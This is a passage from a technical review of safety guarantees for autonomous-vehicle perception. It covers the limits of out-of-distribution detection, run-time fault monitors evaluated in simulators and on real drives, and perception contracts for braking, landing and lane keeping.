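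Their first impossibility theorem states that detection is not learnable if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is possible and the algorithm has at least two different detectors to choose from. The difficulty arises because the two kinds of data can overlap, so that the same foggy image could come from either source. The best detector accepts the image if unfamiliar inputs are rare and rejects it if they are common, but the training data contain no information about how common they are.

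Fang and colleagues proved that this problem can remain even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Their proof covers detectors of limited complexity, which include most neural networks, if the detectors can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many. They conjectured that limited complexity would be enough if some available detector made no errors.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved the conjecture. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite sample of familiar numbers doesn't reveal which number to reject. They also proved that if the only assumption is that there is no overlap, detection remains unlearnable even when the algorithm can choose any detector.

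If a fraction α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α). For α = 0.1, this lower bound is 9 percent. A detector that never raises an alarm would have an error rate of 10 percent in that case, so training can guarantee an improvement of at most one percentage point.

However, Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions that make detection learnable. If every unfamiliar input is farther than a known distance τ from all the familiar ones, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training image and reject the rest. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training images fill in the familiar region. If the region's size has a known limit, engineers can calculate in advance how many images are enough. Otherwise the algorithm can still determine when to stop collecting images, but no fixed number works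 in every case.

The gap is hard to justify on a road. Suppose a distant ladder changes 50 pixels by 100 brightness levels, and a passing cloud changes all 2,352 pixels of an 84 × 28 image by 20 levels. The straight-line distance between the grey images before and after the change is 707 for the ladder and 970 for the cloud. A detector that flags the ladder would also flag the cloud, unless it had seen similar light in training. A network may map images to features that separate ladders widely from empty roads, but nobody can check the gap for objects that no camera has recorded.

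Two other conditions have similar problems. One limits how abruptly the probability density can change, and the engineer has to know the limit. The other requires the familiar region to be convex, with a density over it. Street images don't meet the convexity requirement, because the average of any two familiar images would also have to be familiar, and averaging pictures of two different streets doesn't produce a picture of a street.

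Detectors can still be useful despite these results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because benchmark data are easier than the worst case, and Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A detector's record on the kinds of unfamiliar input it has been tested on is therefore useful evidence, but it does not show that the detector will work on all other kinds.

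### Estimating the error rate without labels

A vehicle that can tell its surroundings have changed still needs to know how often its perception is now wrong. A fleet can record millions of images in a new town, but labelling them is slow. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied whether the unlabelled images are enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy. They assume perfect knowledge of the labelled data from the old town and of the distribution of images in the new one. For an arbitrary classifier, the accuracy can be calculated if and only if these data and the engineer's assumptions determine a single relation between images and labels in the new town.

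If the data determine how images relate to labels, they also determine a classifier's accuracy, because accuracy follows from the images and that relation. Conversely, suppose that two different relations both fit the data. They give different labels to some images, so some classifier agrees with one relation more often than with the other. The data don't determine which relation is true, so they don't determine that classifier's accuracy.

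An example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a network flags 90 percent of pedestrians and 30 percent of other upright objects, such as poles. On test data with equal numbers of each, it is right 80 percent of the time. In a new town it flags 36 percent of all upright objects, and these flags are the only data available.

| Assumption about the new town | Pedestrians among all objects | Pedestrians among flagged objects | Accuracy |
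|---|---|---|---|
| The network flags each kind of object as often as before | 10% | 25% | 72% |
| A flagged or unflagged object is a pedestrian as often as before | 35% | 75% | 83% |

The first assumption is called label shift and the second covariate shift. The accuracy can be calculated under either one, but the flags fit both equally well. Garg and colleagues prove that no single method can be right in all such cases. With neither assumption, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

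Without further assumptions, labelled data from one town and unlabelled data from a new one are also not enough to find the best predictor for the new town. Garg and colleagues cite 2010 work by Ben-David and colleagues for this result.

Accuracy estimates can still be good in practice. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old images above it equals the model's known accuracy on those images. The share of new images above the same threshold is then their estimate of accuracy on the new images. On their benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. They also say that the method must fail for some kinds of shift, and without labels an engineer cannot tell whether the current shift is one of them.

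A 2026 result puts a number on the cost. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, considers a detector that adjusts its threshold using unlabelled data and must raise false alarms on at most 10 percent of familiar inputs. Suppose that 14.5 percent of the inputs now score above the old threshold, which 10 percent of familiar inputs used to exceed. There are two possible explanations:

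- Familiar inputs have changed and score higher than before, and nothing unfamiliar has appeared.
- Familiar inputs are unchanged, but 5 percent of all inputs are now unfamiliar and score like the top tenth of the familiar ones. They and the usual high scorers add up to 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 14.5 percent.

The scores can have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so the detector must choose the same threshold. The false-alarm limit in the first case allows it to flag at most 10 of those 14.5 percentage points. In the second case, the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly among the high scorers, so it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69 percent, of them, while a detector calibrated with labels would catch them all.

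Balachandran's own method kept false alarms below the limit in all 1,695 test cases where the data had clearly shifted. In the median case, it caught 67 percent as many unfamiliar inputs as a detector calibrated with labels. This is close to the worst-case figure of 69 percent, but Balachandran notes that the test outliers were easier than the worst case, so a better method may exist for them. The tests used photographs, text and scanned documents, none of them from driving.

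### No formula for a pedestrian

A claim must be stated precisely before it can be proved. The braking rule is easy to state precisely because distances and speeds are numbers. But "the network detects every pedestrian" is imprecise without a definition of which images contain a pedestrian, and nobody has written one in terms of pixel values. Seshia and colleagues described this problem in 2018, and it remains open. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, list writing specifications among the main research challenges. They note that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, whereas the network's input is pixels.

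This is an obstacle rather than a proved impossibility. There are finitely many digital images, so a complete list of those that people would label as containing a pedestrian could exist in principle, though no one could write it down. Even that list would sometimes be wrong about what is on the street, because a person and a life-size photograph of one can produce the same image. By the argument about the painted boulder, no formula that uses only the pixels is right in both cases.

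One partial solution defines a concept by examples. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, a trained network turns each image into a list of numbers. A condition holds if this list is close enough to that of a reference image. In one of the paper's examples, the condition is that a robot's gripper is not holding an object, and the distance threshold is 0.409. Four successive frames are at distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth, when the gripper has grasped the object.

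This gives a precise condition that software can check, but its meaning depends on the encoder. The paper acknowledges that closeness between the lists may not match the intended distinction. For example, a pedestrian in an unusual costume could be far from every reference image, and the monitor would then correctly evaluate a condition that differs from the intended one.

Engineers can sometimes specify a perception task without relying on a word such as "pedestrian". Signs have official drawings, so Ladner and colleagues could calculate the images a sign can produce. For braking, a requirement such as "no solid object within the stopping distance" may be enough, and it applies equally to a pedestrian, a ladder and a boulder. That requirement doesn't help a planner predict where the object will go next. Zheng and colleagues propose that perception modules have stated conditions under which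 their outputs are meant to be reliable, and output "unknown" when those conditions fail. The module must then detect the failure, which can again require a learned monitor.

### Monitors that need monitoring

If a second network monitors the first, the vehicle needs a guarantee for the monitor too. Training the monitor on labelled successes and failures cannot provide that guarantee on its own. Suppose there are n possible inputs, and engineers have labelled the perception output as right or wrong on m of them. By a counting argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ different monitors agree with every label. On any unlabelled input, exactly half of them report an error. Choosing among them requires an assumption about how inputs are related.

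*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) objects that no real learning problem is this unstructured. Similar inputs usually have similar labels, and assumptions of this kind make learning possible within the range of the training data. The paper also proves a limit on learning outside that range, which holds even for smooth and simple relationships. The limit is a bound on how often any selection rule, including cross-validation, can pick the right one of two processes using data from inside the range. The bound is restrictive when the number of samples is far below σ²/ε², where σ is the noise and ε is the difference between the processes inside the range.

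For instance, two formulas for a network's distance error might agree to within 1 cm up to 60 m and differ by 5 m at 100 m. If individual errors scatter by 1 m, σ²/ε² is 10,000. An engineer with far fewer than 10,000 measurements, all taken within the first 60 m, cannot reliably tell which formula to use at 100 m. Unlike the limit from the counting argument, this one disappears with enough data.

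Adding a third network to check the second helps only if their failures are sufficiently independent. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of failures would together miss 1 percent if their misses were independent, but 10 percent if they missed the same ones. Monitors trained on the same daytime images may well fail on the same night scenes.

Letting a monitor learn on the road can make it worse. Balachandran tested detectors that add the most unusual-looking inputs to a collection of "unfamiliar" examples and compare later inputs with it. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, the detector adds familiar ones by mistake. Similar familiar inputs then look unusual too, which leads to more mistakes. When 1 percent of inputs were unfamiliar and these arrived in bursts, this harmed detection in all 96 experimental settings. In a typical run, familiar inputs soon made up more than 90 percent of the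 collection.

The remedy was to judge each addition against a fixed set of familiar examples. The share of wrong additions then never exceeded 11.1 percent, but detection was no better than with a detector that didn't learn. The proof assumes that familiar inputs on the road are exchangeable with the fixed set, the same assumption that conformal prediction needs.

A chain of monitors therefore has to end with a check whose guarantee does not come from training. The eigenvalue test for an optimality certificate meets this requirement because it relies only on arithmetic. A conformal threshold meets it too, but its guarantee also relies on calibration data that resemble what the vehicle encounters on the road.

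### Which guarantees are missing, and why

Some missing guarantees need only faster software or better models, while others would be impossible on any computer. Those in the first group of this table become possible with the additions in the last column.

| Missing guarantee | Why it is missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A small error in both of two very different scenes that give the same input | Impossible in principle | Another sensor or viewpoint |
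| Narrow sets with the chosen coverage for every single image | Impossible in principle | A fixed list of groups, or assumptions about the distribution |
| Detection of every kind of unfamiliar input | Impossible in principle | A known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs |
| The error rate in a new town, from unlabelled images alone | Impossible in principle | Labels, or a known kind of shift |
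| A nearly optimal estimate for every set of matches with outliers | Computationally hard | Inputs easier than the worst case |
| The exact output range of every ReLU network | Computationally hard | Looser bounds, or few varying inputs |
| A bound on the true pose error from an estimation contract | Depends on the number and noise of the true inliers, which software cannot confirm | Independent measurements |
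| Conformal coverage in new weather | Depends on a limit on the shift, which needs labels to check | Labelled images from that weather |
| An optimality certificate for large matching problems between two camera frames | Not yet built | Faster solvers and hardware |
| Shape checks that accept most correct car poses | Not yet built | Better pose networks and shape models |
| A usable specification of a pedestrian | Not yet built, and pixels alone cannot separate a person from a perfect picture of one | Requirements stated over solid objects and distances |

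## Experiments with run-time monitors

A run-time monitor can detect perception faults even when it cannot bound the error of an estimate, but only experiments can show how well it does so. Its recall is the share of real faults it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The warning time, from the alarm to the collision that would otherwise follow, must be long enough for the vehicle to react.

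Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide poor performance because faults are rare. Suppose one check in 1,000 contains a fault, and a monitor catches 80 percent of faults but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of healthy checks. Its accuracy is about 99 percent, but in 100,000 checks it raises 80 true alarms and 999 false ones, so 93 percent of its alarms are false. At ten checks a second, a vehicle that braked for every alarm would brake needlessly about every ten seconds. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more faults.

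### Comparing a camera, a lidar and a radar

A monitor doesn't need to know the true scene to notice that two detectors disagree about it. Suppose separate programs detect obstacles from a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the monitor compares each pair of results:

| What happened | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector failed | Agree | Agree | Agree |
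| The camera missed a pedestrian | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| The radar reported a ghost | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| The camera and the lidar missed the same pedestrian | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| All three missed the same pedestrian | Agree | Agree | Agree |

If only the camera fails, both comparisons that involve it show a disagreement, so the monitor can identify the camera as faulty. But if the camera and the lidar miss the same pedestrian, the pattern of disagreements is the same as when the radar detects an object that isn't there. A monitor that assumes a single fault then wrongly identifies the radar as faulty.

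In the 1960s, computer engineers studied how to identify faults in machines whose processors test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applied their theory to perception, and *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extended it to unreliable tests. A set of tests is κ-diagnosable if, whenever at most κ faults are present, every possible pattern of results identifies exactly which ones they are.

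If each test compares two outputs and can wrongly pass only when both are faulty, κ-diagnosability requires κ ≤ (N − 1)/2, where N is the number of possible faults. With one possible fault per detector, three detectors allow κ = 1. Identifying two simultaneous faults takes at least five detectors, because with four, two that made the same mistake would tie with the two that were right. κ-diagnosability also requires enough comparisons between the detectors.

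### Ten scenarios in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately from camera, lidar and radar data, and a fusion module combines the results. For each of the four outputs, the researchers defined three faults: a missing or ghost obstacle, a position error of more than 2.5 m, and a wrong class. Every 0.3 s, 18 tests compared the six pairs of outputs, with one test per pair for each kind of fault. The ten scenarios, set at different times of day and in different weather, included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck, and two turkeys on the road.

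How many faults these tests can identify depends on how far each test can be trusted:

| Assumption about each test | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever something it checks is faulty | Up to 5 |
| It may also pass if everything it checks is faulty | Up to 3 |
| It may pass whenever anything it checks is faulty | None |

The last assumption is the realistic one here, and Antonante and colleagues used it for their deterministic monitor. The test for missing obstacles only compares the number of obstacles in two outputs. If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a nonexistent obstacle elsewhere, the numbers match and the test passes. The position test may then fail, but it would report a misplaced obstacle instead of a missing one. The fused output adds tests but not a fourth sensor, so a pedestrian that the camera and the lidar both miss may well be missing from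 the fused output too.

The deterministic monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. A probabilistic version learns from labelled runs how often each test detects a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. For example, suppose a test detects a camera fault with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm about a healthy lidar with probability 0.05. If only the camera is faulty, the test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The monitor combines such probabilities in a factor graph and searches for the most likely set of faults. Other versions use graph neural networks, which learn to predict the faults directly from the test results.

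The factor graph reached an accuracy of 96.72 percent on output faults, the best of all the methods. The test set consisted of 165 checks with 12 possible output faults each, or 1,980 verdicts. The published precision and recall correspond to these counts:

| Monitor | Faults found | Faults missed | False reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that never reports a fault | 0 | 146 | 0 | 92.6% |
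| Best graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 89 | 57 | 13 | 96.5% |
| Factor graph | 98 | 48 | 17 | 96.7% |

The best monitor therefore missed a third of the faults, and its accuracy was only four percentage points above that of a program that never reports a fault. On the easier question of whether any output was faulty, a simple monitor that raised an alarm whenever any test failed did just as well as the factor graph. It was right in 89.1 percent of checks, compared with 88.5 percent for the factor graph. The factor graph sometimes attributes a failed test to a false alarm, which helps it locate faults but can hide a real one.

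Comparing successive frames as well as different sensors raised the best precision on output faults from about 90 to 97 percent. Computing time was not an obstacle, since each factor-graph check took 0.8 ms without these extra comparisons and 2.5 ms with them.

The data were limited, however. The 1,650 checks used for training, validation and testing amount to about eight minutes of driving, and the training and test data came from the same ten scenarios. Antonante and colleagues also derived a bound on the average number of mistakes per check, which adds a margin to the observed average. For the factor graph's output faults, the observed average on the test set is 0.39, and at 95 percent confidence the formula gives

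0.39 + 12 · √(ln 40 / (2 · 165)) ≈ 1.7

The bound assumes independent checks, and checks 0.3 s apart in the same scene are not independent.

### Seven seconds before a deer

A separate scenario, which was not in the monitor's training data, measured the warning time. A deer crossed the road ahead of the vehicle. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the comparison failed and the monitor reported a missing obstacle in the camera's output. The first alarm came 7.19 s before the collision. At 8.43 m/s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the vehicle would have needed 1.4 s to stop. The monitor was not connected to the brakes, so the test measured only the time available for a response.

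The alarm then stopped, although the deer was still a danger. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but neither the lidar nor the camera detected it. Their outputs matched, both showing a clear road, as they do when both sensors miss the same pedestrian. The alarm returned when the radar detected the deer again. A vehicle that resumed normal driving as soon as the alarm stopped would have lost part of its warning time. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding memory to the test, because an obstacle is unlikely to have disappeared.

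Ten repetitions of the scenario in different light and weather gave an average warning of 7.54 s and no false alarms. Ten runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if a quarter of such runs produced a false alarm, ten runs would still have none about one time in 18.

### A pedestrian must not vanish

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about how data may change over time. A monitor that uses it can find faults with only one sensor. One useful rule is that a detected pedestrian must not vanish or change class between frames without being hidden:

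for every object p and every frame t: if p is a pedestrian in frame t, then in frame t + 1 it is a pedestrian, or it is hidden, or it is out of view

To check the rule, the software needs a tracker. Suppose it has tracked a pedestrian 15 m ahead, walking at 1.5 m/s. In the next frame, 0.1 s later, she should be about 15 cm from her last position. If the software detects no pedestrian near there, and no nearer object blocks the line of sight, the rule is broken. The detections in one of the two frames must be wrong, unless the tracker linked the wrong detections or the software misjudged what was hidden. The violation doesn't show which of these happened.

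The rule checks only whether detections are consistent across frames, so it can hold even when they are wrong. It holds if the network misses a pedestrian in every frame, because there is no detection to vanish. It also holds if the network labels a poster of a person as a pedestrian in every frame. A brief flicker in the detections of a distant pedestrian breaks the rule, although it may not affect braking.

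Early work added the network's confidence to such rules. Antonante and colleagues quote an example in Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which requires an object that is a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 to remain a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 for the next five frames. If the probabilities in those frames are 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.61 and 0.66, the rule holds with a margin of 0.01, because the lowest is 0.61. This margin, known as robustness, is positive if the rule holds and negative if it is broken. A monitor can report a violation as soon as one value is too low, but it needs all five frames to confirm that the rule held.

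PerceMon, which Balakrishnan and colleagues presented in 2021, is a tool for monitoring perception systems online. Spatio-temporal perception logic, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues published in 2024, combines the timed logic with spatial reasoning. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, the combined logic allows rules about all the objects in a frame and about regions in two or three dimensions, so a rule can refer to how much two bounding boxes overlap as well as to their classes.

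### Estimating the quantities in a rule

Two monitors from 2026 work on learned representations of images instead of lists of detected objects. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the quantities that safety rules use, such as the clearance in front of a vehicle, and uses conformal prediction to turn each estimate into a lower bound. The monitor certifies that a rule holds if the lower bound on the rule's margin is above zero, and otherwise reports "uncertain".

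One calibration can be used for many rules. The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and the margin of "A or B" is the larger. Replacing each margin with a valid lower bound therefore gives a valid lower bound for the combined rule. An engineer can add a new combination without retraining the network.

Hoxha and colleagues compared two monitors for rules that cover several frames, such as "the clearance has stayed sufficient for the last 16 steps". The rolling monitor estimates the current clearance in every frame and stores the results. Its safety allowance must cover the worst error in any of those frames, so it grows with the length of the rule. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the lowest clearance over the whole period. This quantity is harder to learn, but the monitor's allowance grows much less. For the 16-step rule in a simulated pedestrian crossing,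 the semantic-basis monitor needed an allowance of 0.56, compared with 2.25 for the rolling monitor.

They also used 567 test scenarios of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The network received small bird's-eye pictures of the surrounding vehicles instead of camera images, so the test left out the difficult step of finding those vehicles in sensor data.

Both monitors met their 90 percent coverage target but still missed dangerous moments. The table shows the results for a five-frame rule on one of the quantities the paper classes as safety-critical. The rule actually held in 96 percent of time steps. The baseline is an older method that allows for the error in each frame separately.

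| Monitor | Time steps certified safe | Wrong certificates | Unsafe time steps certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.5% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Rolling | 71.9% | 0.6% | 10.4% |
| Semantic-basis | 85.0% | 1.5% | 31.9% |

The semantic-basis monitor certified almost a third of the unsafe time steps as safe. This is consistent with its guarantee, which allows errors at up to 10 percent of randomly chosen time steps. Only 4 percent of the time steps were unsafe, so the monitor could have certified every unsafe one as safe and still met the guarantee.

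A stricter calibration requires all bounds in a scenario to be valid at once with 90 percent probability. It produced no wrong certificates in these tests, but the share of time steps certified for this rule fell to 52.0 percent for the semantic-basis monitor and 46.1 percent for the rolling one. For another safety-critical quantity, the rule held in 62 percent of time steps but the monitors certified only 4.3 and 3.0 percent, so a vehicle that treated every "uncertain" as an alarm would raise one at almost every time step.

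### Comparing images with reference images

The distance conditions in Embedding Temporal Logic compare each image with reference images instead of using estimated quantities. Tests in a simple navigation task show how the choice of threshold affects missed events and false reports. One threshold balanced precision and recall, and another was chosen by conformal calibration to reduce missed events. When the monitor had to detect that a simulated robot had reached its goal, the calibrated threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For every 100 moments at the goal, the monitor recognised ten more but made about 25 false reports instead of 12.

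On real recordings of robot arms, the method's F1 score averaged 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, on the same task. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. The comparison covered five recordings, and in one the method got the order of the steps wrong because its representations of different steps overlapped. None of the tests involved road traffic.

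### Sixty rules in two hours of driving

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, tested a temporal-logic monitor on a real vehicle. It ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer that costs about $55, during a 120-minute drive of 87 km in cities and on highways. The monitor checked 60 rules 85 times a second, which adds up to 612,000 cycles. Each cycle had to finish within 11.76 ms, and the slowest took 11.09 ms. (The paper says that a rival tool, RTAMT, exceeded this deadline by a factor of 47, but its own figure of 47 ms is only about four times the deadline.)

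Some of SENTIL's rules concern probabilities, for example

P(the distance stays above the minimum for the next 10 s) ≥ 0.99

To check such a rule, the software needs a model of the sensor noise, which engineers fit to pairs of sensor readings and true values. The software uses the model to generate many possible versions of the current data, calculates the rule's margin for each, and counts how often the margin is positive. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 versions, according to the bound Quansah and Bonnah use. They do not state how many the Raspberry Pi generated per cycle.

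This confidence covers only the error from using a limited number of versions. If the noise model is wrong, the estimated probability can be wrong too, however many versions the software generates. For example, if the perception system misses a pedestrian, adding noise to the positions of detected obstacles does not add the pedestrian, so the rule appears to hold in every version.

During the drive, the monitor flagged 23 violations, cases in which the data broke one of its 60 rules. The rules covered lane keeping, following distance, acceleration, predicted collision probability and the confidence of sensor fusion. In three cases, the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below its threshold while the vehicle merged in dense traffic. Quansah and Bonnah do not break down the other 20, many of which may have been correct reports of how the car was driving rather than signs of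 a perception fault.

Nobody compared the verdicts with an independent record of the traffic. The paper doesn't report how many alarms were false or how many violations were missed, so the drive provides no estimate of precision or recall. If all 23 alarms were false, the vehicle had a false alarm about every five minutes. The 612,000 cycles show that the monitor is fast enough and stable on cheap hardware, which was an open question for probabilistic rules, but they do not measure how well it detects faults.

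### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors examine the input instead of the output. None can recognise every kind of unfamiliar input without further assumptions, so their performance has to be measured for particular kinds.

The Apollo experiments do not provide such a measurement. The camera and lidar detectors each had a possible fault named "out-of-distribution sample", but Antonante and colleagues marked this fault as present whenever the detector's output was wrong, and a network can also be wrong about a familiar scene. None of the 18 tests measured how unusual an image was. The factor graph's accuracy of 83 percent on faults in the modules shows how well it traced wrong outputs to their source.

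The tests of Embedding Temporal Logic included two detectors that measure how unfamiliar an image is. PCA-kmeans groups the representations of successful runs into clusters and measures how far a new image is from the nearest cluster. The other detector, logpZO, learns the distribution of these representations and gives a high score to images that are unlikely under it. Both had to recognise failures in simulated robot-arm tasks.

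Their results varied widely between tasks. logpZO reached an F1 score of 0.992 when the arm had to pick up an object and place it, but its average over three tasks was only 0.790. Sorting coloured blocks was the hardest task for every method, and the best score on it, from Embedding Temporal Logic itself, was 0.593. PCA-kmeans fell from 0.815 on picking and placing to 0.585 on sorting. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar situations in the sorting task changed the representations less distinctly. An engineer who had tested logpZO only on picking and placing would have expected almost perfect detection. These figures cannot be applied to roads, but they are a reason to test a detector in each setting where a vehicle will use it.

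Benchmarks for such detectors often set the threshold to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs, then report the false-alarm rate on familiar ones. Even a rate of 5 percent, which may look good on a benchmark, is far too high for a vehicle that checks ten frames a second, because it would average one false alarm every two seconds.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the system respond only after several consecutive alarms. If the errors in successive frames were independent, five consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 94 hours. But a wet road that looks unfamiliar in one frame will probably look unfamiliar in the next four, so the real improvement could be much smaller. Waiting for five alarms also delays every correct response by at least 0.4 s, during which a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 8 m.

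## Tests of the whole vehicle: perception contracts and fallback controllers

Many perception errors don't change how a vehicle drives. If a car 80 m ahead appears to be 82 m away, the planner will probably do what it would have done with the correct distance. Engineers can therefore ask whether an estimate is accurate enough to keep the vehicle safe. This requirement is weaker than correctness, and it shows which errors a monitor can ignore.

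### How much error the brakes can tolerate

Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary car at 20 m/s. Its brakes act 0.5 s after the sensors record the scene and then slow it by 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

20 · 0.5 + 20²/(2 · 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m

If the perception software may overestimate the distance by up to 2 m, the vehicle must brake at a reported distance of 45.3 m, because the car could then be only 43.3 m away. If the software instead underestimates the distance by 2 m, the vehicle brakes when the car is 47.3 m away and stops 4 m short of it. The vehicle loses a little time by braking early, but it would hit the car if the software overestimated the distance by more than 2 m.

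Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver can be sure of not speeding by staying 5 mph below the limit, but only if they know the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois turned such margins into a method of proof. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a function M that gives, for each true state x of the vehicle, a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. The contract has to meet two conditions:

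- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the software's actual estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the vehicle stays within its safety limits whenever all its estimates lie in M(x), whatever their exact values.

In the braking example, M(d) contains every distance up to d + 2 m, and the stopping calculation proves correctness. If conformance also holds, the real vehicle is safe, because the proof covers every estimate its controller can receive. The proof requires a model of the vehicle's motion and controller but no analysis of the network's weights.

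Li and colleagues learn the contract from simulated data. They sample states and environments, run the perception software on each one, and fit a function that predicts the typical estimate for each state. They then fit a radius around this prediction large enough to include a chosen share of the samples. Another program computes all the states the vehicle could reach if its estimates varied freely within the contract. If any of these states break the safety limits, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes environments in which perception works badly, and learns a tighter contract for the rest. It stops when it has proved safety for the remaining environments or found a set of starting positions from which the vehicle fails.

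### A landing aircraft and a racing drone

The first test was a simulated aircraft landing from 2.3 km away. A network marked keypoints on the runway, and a geometric solver computed the aircraft's pose from them. The ambient brightness and sun angle varied. After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm had a contract tight enough to prove a safe landing.

The remaining environments formed an irregular region. At certain sun angles, glare hid the runway keypoints under normal ambient light, so the algorithm removed those conditions. When the ambient light was dimmer, sunlight from the same angles made up for the dimness and perception was reliable. An engineer who tested one factor at a time could easily have missed this interaction.

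The second test used a simulated drone flying through a series of gates in varying fog and light. The drone estimated its position with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the camera images.

| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that met the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe runs in the accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in the removed environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

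The contrast between accepted and removed environments is good evidence that the method identifies dangerous conditions. However, the proof of correctness assumes that every estimate meets the contract, and 7.6 percent of the aircraft samples and 27.6 percent of the drone samples did not (first row).

In the 30 aircraft runs, 98.6 percent of about 30,000 estimates met the contract, so there were roughly 14 violations per landing. The aircraft still landed safely each time, probably because a brief error barely changes its path. This test result is encouraging, but it does not follow from the theorem.

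The figure of 92.4 percent also has a statistical margin. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which for 40,000 independent samples gives 99.9 percent confidence that the true share is no more than about 0.9 percentage points below the measured one. The inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. Testing the contract on fresh samples would avoid this problem. In either case, the margin covers only environments sampled in the same way, and Li and colleagues list distribution shift as a limitation.

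Before these flight tests, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) applied a similar method to lane keeping, using the LaneNet detector and a simulated electric car. In January 2024, according to Quanta Magazine, the company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to use them on an experimental aircraft. The article gives no results.

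### Using a contract while driving

A contract starts from the true state, which the vehicle does not know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore reverse it. For an estimate y, they define

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

as the set of all true states that could have produced y. The vehicle then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the real one. With a reported distance of 45.3 m and a possible overestimate of 2 m, the riskiest true distance is 43.3 m, so the vehicle brakes. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a similar approach, in which a learned function gives the controller an error bound for each perceived value.

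Choosing the riskiest state works well for braking, because a command that stops the vehicle within 43 m also stops it within 50 m. It is harder to justify for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane has to steer right, but the same command would take a car near the right edge out of the lane. If risk means distance from the centre, both cars have the same risk but need opposite commands. Miao and colleagues assume that a command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one, and they tuned their risk function by trial and error to meet this condition.

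Miao and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, on a task that combined lane keeping with following another car. The 54 scenarios covered three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the vehicle was safe in all 54. With the networks YOLO and LaneNet, it left its lane or hit the car ahead in 45 scenarios, including every scenario with fog or rain. The researchers had deliberately made the fog and rain severe.

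To learn the reversed contract, they trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. Each query draws new weights and gives a slightly different state, so repeated queries produce a set. This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. The results differed greatly between the steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
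|---|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

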